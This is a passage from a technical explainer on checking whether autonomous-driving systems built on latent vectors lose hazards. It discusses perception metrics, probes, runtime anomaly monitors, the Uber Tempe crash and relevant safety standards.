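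The paths that students copy add a further mismatch because they cover four seconds in both systems, so they may include braking for someone who appears only in the third second. Recorded human paths have the same flaw. DriveZero's 64 proposals can include both a cautious path and a fast one, and its scoring branch could learn to prefer the cautious path if its training scenes contained enough such surprises, but *DriveZero* does not measure this.

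One fix is to limit the expert to what the student can see. Nguyen and colleagues took a rule-based expert for CARLA and removed road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view from its input, allowing for darkness and weather. They also reduced its reliance on exact speeds. The modified expert brakes near visible hazards instead of waiting for a predicted collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning. With the same student network and the same amount of data, the student's driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The expert's own score stayed at 73, so the student's gain did not come from the expert driving better.

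They made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much came from hiding road users. They also leave open whether the approach works for teachers that learn. The equivalent for a teacher like DriveRL would be deleting hidden road users from its input during reinforcement learning. The teacher would then hit some of them, and could learn to slow down beside parked vans.

Another fix is to train the camera policy itself with reward. In the example, a policy that chooses its speed from the image and is penalised for each collision would settle on 5 m/s. PerlAD trains its speed choice this way, and on a CARLA benchmark of four kinds of occlusion it averaged 86.8, against 78.0 for the next best system. The systems differ in many other ways, so reward may not explain the gap. PerlAD's reward also penalises distance from the path recorded by a privileged expert, which brings back some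 of the teacher's hidden knowledge. Without that term, its score on the ten difficult routes fell from 74.0 to 65.7, partly because the term also teaches the car to obey traffic signs.

Self-play in *Pictura* also trains the camera policy on reward, without a teacher. Rowe and colleagues list the same approach as an open challenge for Gigapixel. With or without a teacher, the simulator has to contain pedestrians who step out from behind vans. Pedestrians in both Gigapixel and DriveRL repeat movements recorded during ordinary driving, where people rarely step out like this.

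## How can engineers tell that the vector has hidden a hazard?

Suppose a car that drives from a 64-number vector hits a pedestrian. The recorded camera frames show the pedestrian, and the recorded driving commands show that the car never braked. The vectors were recorded too, but their numbers have no labels, so engineers can't tell by reading them whether the encoder dropped the pedestrian or the policy failed to respond. Engineers want to find such failures before a crash, and the easiest way is to score the perception part on labelled recordings.

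### What ordinary perception scores leave out

The standard score for an object detector is average precision, which combines the share of real objects it finds with the share of its detections that are real. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to average precision and half to errors in properties such as the position, size, heading and speed of the objects found. Neither score depends on where the car is going. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

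Kaul and colleagues convert each missed object into the braking it would demand. If the gap is $R$, the closing speed is $\Delta v$, the reaction time is $t$ and the object keeps a constant speed, the car has to brake at

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)}$$

One method rates a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid hitting it. With a closing speed of 8 m/s and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car would have to brake at 4.2 m/s² for an object 10 metres ahead and 0.7 m/s² for one 50 metres ahead. The method rates a phantom object by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. On two collections of recorded driving, 65% to 93% of the errors made by three detectors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The ratings are rough because the calculation ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were not in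 the automated car's path. The paper recommends the method for choosing which errors to examine, not for certifying safety.

Although an encoder doesn't output a list of detections, engineers can check one trained on segmentation by comparing its decoder's labels with the correct ones. But the overlap score from this comparison doesn't reflect how dangerous a mistake is. If the test images contain 200 pedestrians of equal size and the decoder misses one completely, the score for pedestrians falls by half a percentage point, whether that person was on the far pavement or in front of the bumper.

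### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner decide which errors matter. Their planner is a network that takes an overhead map with boxes for the surrounding objects. For each quarter of a second over the next four seconds, it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square. It learned from 1.2 million vehicle paths in nuScenes. To score a detector, they run the planner once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $\hat{o}$, and add up the differences:

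$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\;\Vert\;p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat{o})\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position a time $\Delta$ from now. A perfect detector scores 0. As a simplified example, suppose the planner has only two options, and the probability of stopping is 90% when its input includes a pedestrian ahead but 10% when the detector has missed that pedestrian. The divergence is 1.76. If the detector instead misses a car far behind, and the probability of stopping falls from 90% to 89%, the divergence is 0.0005.

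When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS stayed about the same whichever five they chose, but PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. They also asked people which of two flawed detections was more dangerous, using pairs that the two scores ranked in opposite order. Over 75 scenes and 730 answers, people agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time, although some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task.

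A large change of plan is not always a dangerous one. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give the example of a car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that does not exist, which is harmless, and a car that swerves slightly and hits a real one. Their score, TIP, measures the cost of an error in the planner's own terms. It applies to planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility, a number that combines safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. Let $a^*$ be the best action given the true scene $p$, and let $q$ be the scene as the perception system reports it. Then

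$$\text{TIP} = \min_a \Big[\big(U_q(a^*) - U_q(a)\big) - \big(U_p(a^*) - U_p(a)\big)\Big]$$

where $U_q(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in the reported scene. The score shows how far the error reduces the planner's preference for the right action over any alternative.

Suppose a cone stands near the left edge of the road, clear of the car, and the detector places it in the car's path. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the path is clear and −10 if the car hits the cone, and an emergency stop always has a utility of −5. Driving on is better than stopping by 5 in the true scene and worse by 5 in the reported scene, so the error's score is −10. If the detector had misplaced the cone by the same distance onto the pavement, the score would have been 0.

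TIP also accounts for the car's stopping distance when rating how serious an error is. Li and Yang simulated a car travelling at 14 m/s that needed about 30 metres to stop and failed to detect a stationary obstacle. PKL and a distance-weighted score both rated the miss as worse the closer the obstacle was. TIP rated the miss at 30 metres as the worst, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have crashed even with perfect detection.

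They then followed a real detector through 15 rounds of training. NDS tended to keep rising, but neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh round. Li and Yang suggest that later training focused on distant objects, which are numerous and difficult but matter less to the plan. The loss of a separately trained encoder could likewise keep falling without any benefit to the policy. In 258 pairs of scenarios on which two scores disagreed, ten drivers preferred TIP's ranking to NDS's by 82% to 18%, and to PKL's by 61% to 39%.

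Both scores hold only for the planner used to compute them. Neither transfers directly to a latent vector, because they compare a planner's response to a correct input with its response to a flawed one, and nobody can write down the correct latent vector for a scene. A privileged teacher could provide a reference instead. Its critic estimates the return of each action from the simulator's exact state, so engineers could estimate how much return the camera policy loses by choosing a different action from the teacher's. That loss would combine the encoder's faults with the policy's, and would also penalise the policy for hazards no camera could show. None of this work tests the idea on an encoder.

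### Do better scores predict better driving?

These examples overstate the case against ordinary scores. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) connected 16 laser-based detectors to the same planner, drove each one around 36 CARLA routes, and checked which scores had predicted the driving results.

| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
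|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average shift of the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Shift of the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

NDS predicted collisions best, and the two planner-centred measures did worse. Schreier and colleagues used simple distances between planned paths for those two measures, not PKL or TIP. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.61 to 0.95, so the ranking of the top few scores is uncertain. Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, which supports the idea that some errors matter more than others.

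The results concern averages over many errors. A detector that misses fewer objects overall probably misses fewer important ones too, so average precision can help a team choose between detectors. It is a poor guide to whether a detector misses one particular kind of hazard. Schreier and colleagues also supplied the lane and the traffic lights from the simulator, so their test could not show whether a detector or encoder had lost a light's colour.

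Comparing the driving system's actions with an expert's can also mislead engineers. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the average squared error in predicting an expert's actions was only very weakly related to how well a model drove in the CARLA simulator.

### Decoding the vector into a map

A more direct check is to decode the vector into something people can read. In *Interpretable End-to-End Urban Autonomous Driving With Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka trained a car in a CARLA town with 100 other vehicles. Their system compresses a camera image and a laser-scan image, each 64×64 pixels, into 288 numbers that also summarise earlier frames. A decoder turns those numbers into an overhead map that shows the road, the route, the car and the surrounding vehicles. The latent model kept learning while the policy trained, unlike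 a frozen encoder.

The decoded maps helped explain crashes. In one collision at an intersection, the other vehicle was missing from the map. Chen and colleagues suspect that the low image resolution caused this, since a person can hardly see the vehicle in the camera frame. In another crash, the map showed the other vehicle entirely in its own lane, when it was partly in the self-driving car's lane. They suspect that such a position was too rare in the training data.

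The decoded maps differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like a reconstruction loss, this average barely changes when a small object is missing. If a vehicle covers 18 of the map's 4,096 pixels and its colour differs from the road by 1 in one of the three colour channels, leaving it out adds only 0.0015 to the average. A map with an average error of 0.032 could therefore be missing several vehicles. A team that uses decoded maps should count missing road users individually, with a separate count for those in the car's path.

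A map decoded from the vector can make the vector seem to hold more or less information than it does. A decoder that has learned what streets usually look like may draw a plausible junction from very little information, so a good-looking map does not prove that the vector describes the actual junction. An object missing from the map may still be present in the vector, in a form that the decoder failed to learn. Even a correct map does not show how the policy uses the information. Toromanoff's encoder still captured the traffic lights when a policy trained with a poorer reward ran most of them.

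### Probes, and tests of what the policy uses

A probe is a small network or formula that engineers train to predict one chosen quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, from the frozen vector. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat{p} = w^\top z + b$$

Here $z$ is the vector, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. If the prediction is accurate on new scenes, the vector contains the quantity in a simple form. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which applies probes to networks that generate traffic scenarios, adds two controls. The first is a probe with a hidden layer. If it does much better than the linear probe, the information is present but entangled across many entries. The second is to train the same probes on random vectors, where they should predict poorly. If they predict well, the probing procedure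 is at fault.

Each probe tests for one quantity, and results can differ a lot between quantities. *Action-Based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) used linear probes to compare frozen driving encoders. Encoders trained to predict driving actions or their effects did best overall, but mostly because they better captured the car's angle to the road. Averaging the probe results would have hidden how little this training helped with the other quantities.

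A probe can also predict a traffic light's colour when the vector contains nothing about the light. If neighbouring cars nearly always stop at red lights, the probe can infer the colour from those cars. The test scenes therefore need to include junctions with no other cars.

A policy may not use all the information in the vector. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both what information was present and whether the policy used it in several driving models, one of them trained by reinforcement learning. These models receive lists of road users and map elements instead of camera images, so the study concerns the policy's internal representations, not an image encoder's output. The probes predicted which 12.5-metre-wide square of an 8×8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

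Before a collision, the probes' signal for the nearby vehicle stood out clearly only in the last ten steps, or one second, but a car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs two seconds to stop. The evidence is weaker for the policy trained by reinforcement learning, which crashed so rarely that many squares of the grid had too few cases to analyse.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the representation of a single vehicle. Training a probe gives a direction $w$ for each square, and adding that direction to the vehicle's features $g$ makes the model treat the vehicle as heading there:

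$$g' = g + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w^s$$

$S$ is the set of future times and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Moving another vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, or correcting a wrong prediction, changed the reinforcement learning policy's plan in 37 of 58 cases. This is better evidence than a probe alone that the policy uses these predictions, because it shows the effect of changing one thing. However, the plan was read with another probe, the car was not driven with the edited features, and only five of the 58 cases tested a corrected prediction.

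They also removed all other vehicles from the simulated scenes, and the policies left the road more often, although driving should have been easier. The policies had apparently come to rely on other cars as a cue, which checking the vector's accuracy would not have revealed.

Engineers can also test the value of part of the vector by deleting it. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) split the features of two vision encoders into a shared part and a part unique to each, then trained planners on different combinations. The planner given only the shared part scored 83.0 on NAVSIM, while the one given all the features scored 87.5. Because each planner was trained from the start on its own combination, the result shows which information can help a planner, but not which information an existing planner uses. To learn that, engineers have to alter the input of a trained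 policy.

In a simulator, engineers can easily test whether the vector captures a particular hazard, such as a pedestrian, by rendering the same moment with and without it. If the two vectors differ no more than they would after a harmless change, such as a different wall colour, the encoder has lost the pedestrian. If the vectors clearly differ but the policy chooses the same speed, the fault is in the policy. Philion and colleagues ran a similar test on detected objects, deleting them one at a time and measuring how much the plan changed. Engineers can insert only the hazards they think of, so the test can miss others.

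### Alarms that run while the car drives

An unforeseen hazard may make the image unusual, and a VAE tends to rebuild unusual images badly. In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021), Maguire, Ketz and colleagues used poor reconstruction as an alarm in CARLA. They trained a VAE on streets without obstacles. While the car drove, they calculated the average squared error between each frame and its reconstruction, fitted a curve to the last 15 errors and extended it seven steps ahead. The alarm went off if at least the last three predicted errors exceeded a threshold. A separate controller then took over for 30 steps, trying different steering, throttle and brake commands and favouring those that slowed the rise in the error.

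The tests covered nine scenarios with a stationary obstacle on the road, such as a parked car or a vending machine. At about 20 km/h, the car avoided 71% of the collisions. It avoided 24% when the controller chose commands at random and none when the controller took no action.

The alarm went off about 8 metres from the obstacle on average. At 20 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 3 metres to stop, so braking alone should have prevented most of these collisions, but Maguire and colleagues did not compare their controller with an emergency stop. At 50 km/h the same braking takes 19 metres, and a car that started braking 8 metres away would still hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h. Maguire and colleagues also chose the alarm's threshold separately for each scenario from its normal range of errors, and did not report how often the alarm would go off on an ordinary drive.

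An alarm based on average reconstruction error responds late to small objects because they barely change an average over all pixels, just as they barely change the VAE's training loss. A distant pedestrian might add 0.0003 to an average error of about 0.01, so normal variation hides the pedestrian until they fill much more of the image. The alarm may never go off for an object that the VAE reconstructs well, such as a familiar car pulling out of a side road, but it might go off for something harmless and unfamiliar, such as an unusual mural.

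Engineers can also check whether the internal features are unusual. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this on VAD, a planner that learned from recorded driving, using 5,119 frames from nuScenes. One kind of monitor fits a mixture of bell curves to the training features and flags new frames whose features are improbable. Another learns from past failures. For comparison, the researchers also trained a monitor on only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path.

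The table gives the probability that a monitor assigns higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the first column, a failure is a plan that strays more than two metres on average from the human driver's path, or causes a collision that the human avoided.

| Monitor | Stray plan or collision | Passes within 1 m of a road user | Touches the road boundary |
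|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual image features | 0.500 | not given | not given |
| Unusual overhead-map features | 0.526 | not given | not given |
| Learned from the planner's internal features | 0.844 | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| Learned from motion, command and planned path | 0.900 | 0.703 | 0.818 |
| Learned from both | 0.890 | not given | 0.802 |

The alarms for unusual features were at best barely better than guessing. Most of VAD's failures evidently happened in scenes with ordinary features. The same type of alarm worked moderately well on a network that draws lane maps, scoring up to 0.729. Kwon's ensemble of predictors similarly failed to detect lost obstacles.

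The monitors that learned from failures scored much higher, but partly because of how Advani and colleagues define failure. A plan can differ from the human's by two metres just because the car would drive a little faster. For passing too close to another road user, which matters more for safety, the scores were only about 0.70. Internal features also added nothing measurable to the information in the planned path. If the system had refused the fifth of frames that the best monitor in the first column rated riskiest, 17% of the remaining plans would still have been failures, against 31% without a monitor. About four in ten failures would have got through. All these tests used recordings, so a bad plan never changed what the car met next.

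Like the policy, a monitor that receives only the vector cannot detect a pedestrian that the encoder has left out entirely. Detecting such an omission requires a separate source of information, such as another detector working directly from the cameras or radar.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

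The car's radar first detected the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the NTSB's documents. The car hit her at 39 mph (17.4 m/s). At that speed, it would travel nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in about 30 metres. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, each time the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its movement, so the planner lost the evidence that she was steadily crossing the road. The system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely, as WNYC reported in *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking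 Pedestrian*.

The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

The Uber crash shows that a hazard can be visible to the sensors for several seconds and still not reach the planner in a usable form. It is not an example of an encoder failing, because Uber's perception software passed the planner an explicit list of objects with classes and positions rather than a latent vector. A metric based on detections would have counted the pedestrian as found. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Training labels that cover only what their designers foresaw have the same weakness.

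The specific mechanism does not carry over to a latent vector, which has no class label that can flip from "vehicle" to "bicycle". A recurrent network also does not discard an object's history when its class changes, although its memory of the object can fade. But a similar crash with a latent pipeline would be harder to investigate. The NTSB could reconstruct what the software had concluded about the woman second by second because the interface consisted of named objects. With a latent vector, investigators would have to rely on decoders and probes, which have the weaknesses already described.

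### What operators disclose and what standards ask

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, outlined its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). The perception network passes learned vectors to the networks that predict and plan, and training can use driving errors to adjust all of these networks. The system also produces explicit objects and road features, so engineers have something readable to test while the planner keeps the richer signal of the vectors. A separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it. The paper includes no measurements of what the vectors retain or how often the checking layer intervenes.

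The safety standard closest to this problem is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function is inadequate, as when a working encoder leaves out a pedestrian. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard, was published in December 2024 and applies the same kind of reasoning to machine learning in road vehicles. Developers following it specify safety requirements for the learned component and its training data, and document an argument that the component meets them.

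UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping and requires authorities to audit the manufacturer's safety processes as well as test the vehicle. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the text of a broader regulation for automated driving systems, built around a safety case that the manufacturer must present and defend. None of these documents specifies how much of a scene a latent vector must retain, so the manufacturer has to choose the decoders, probes and alarms and show that they are good enough.
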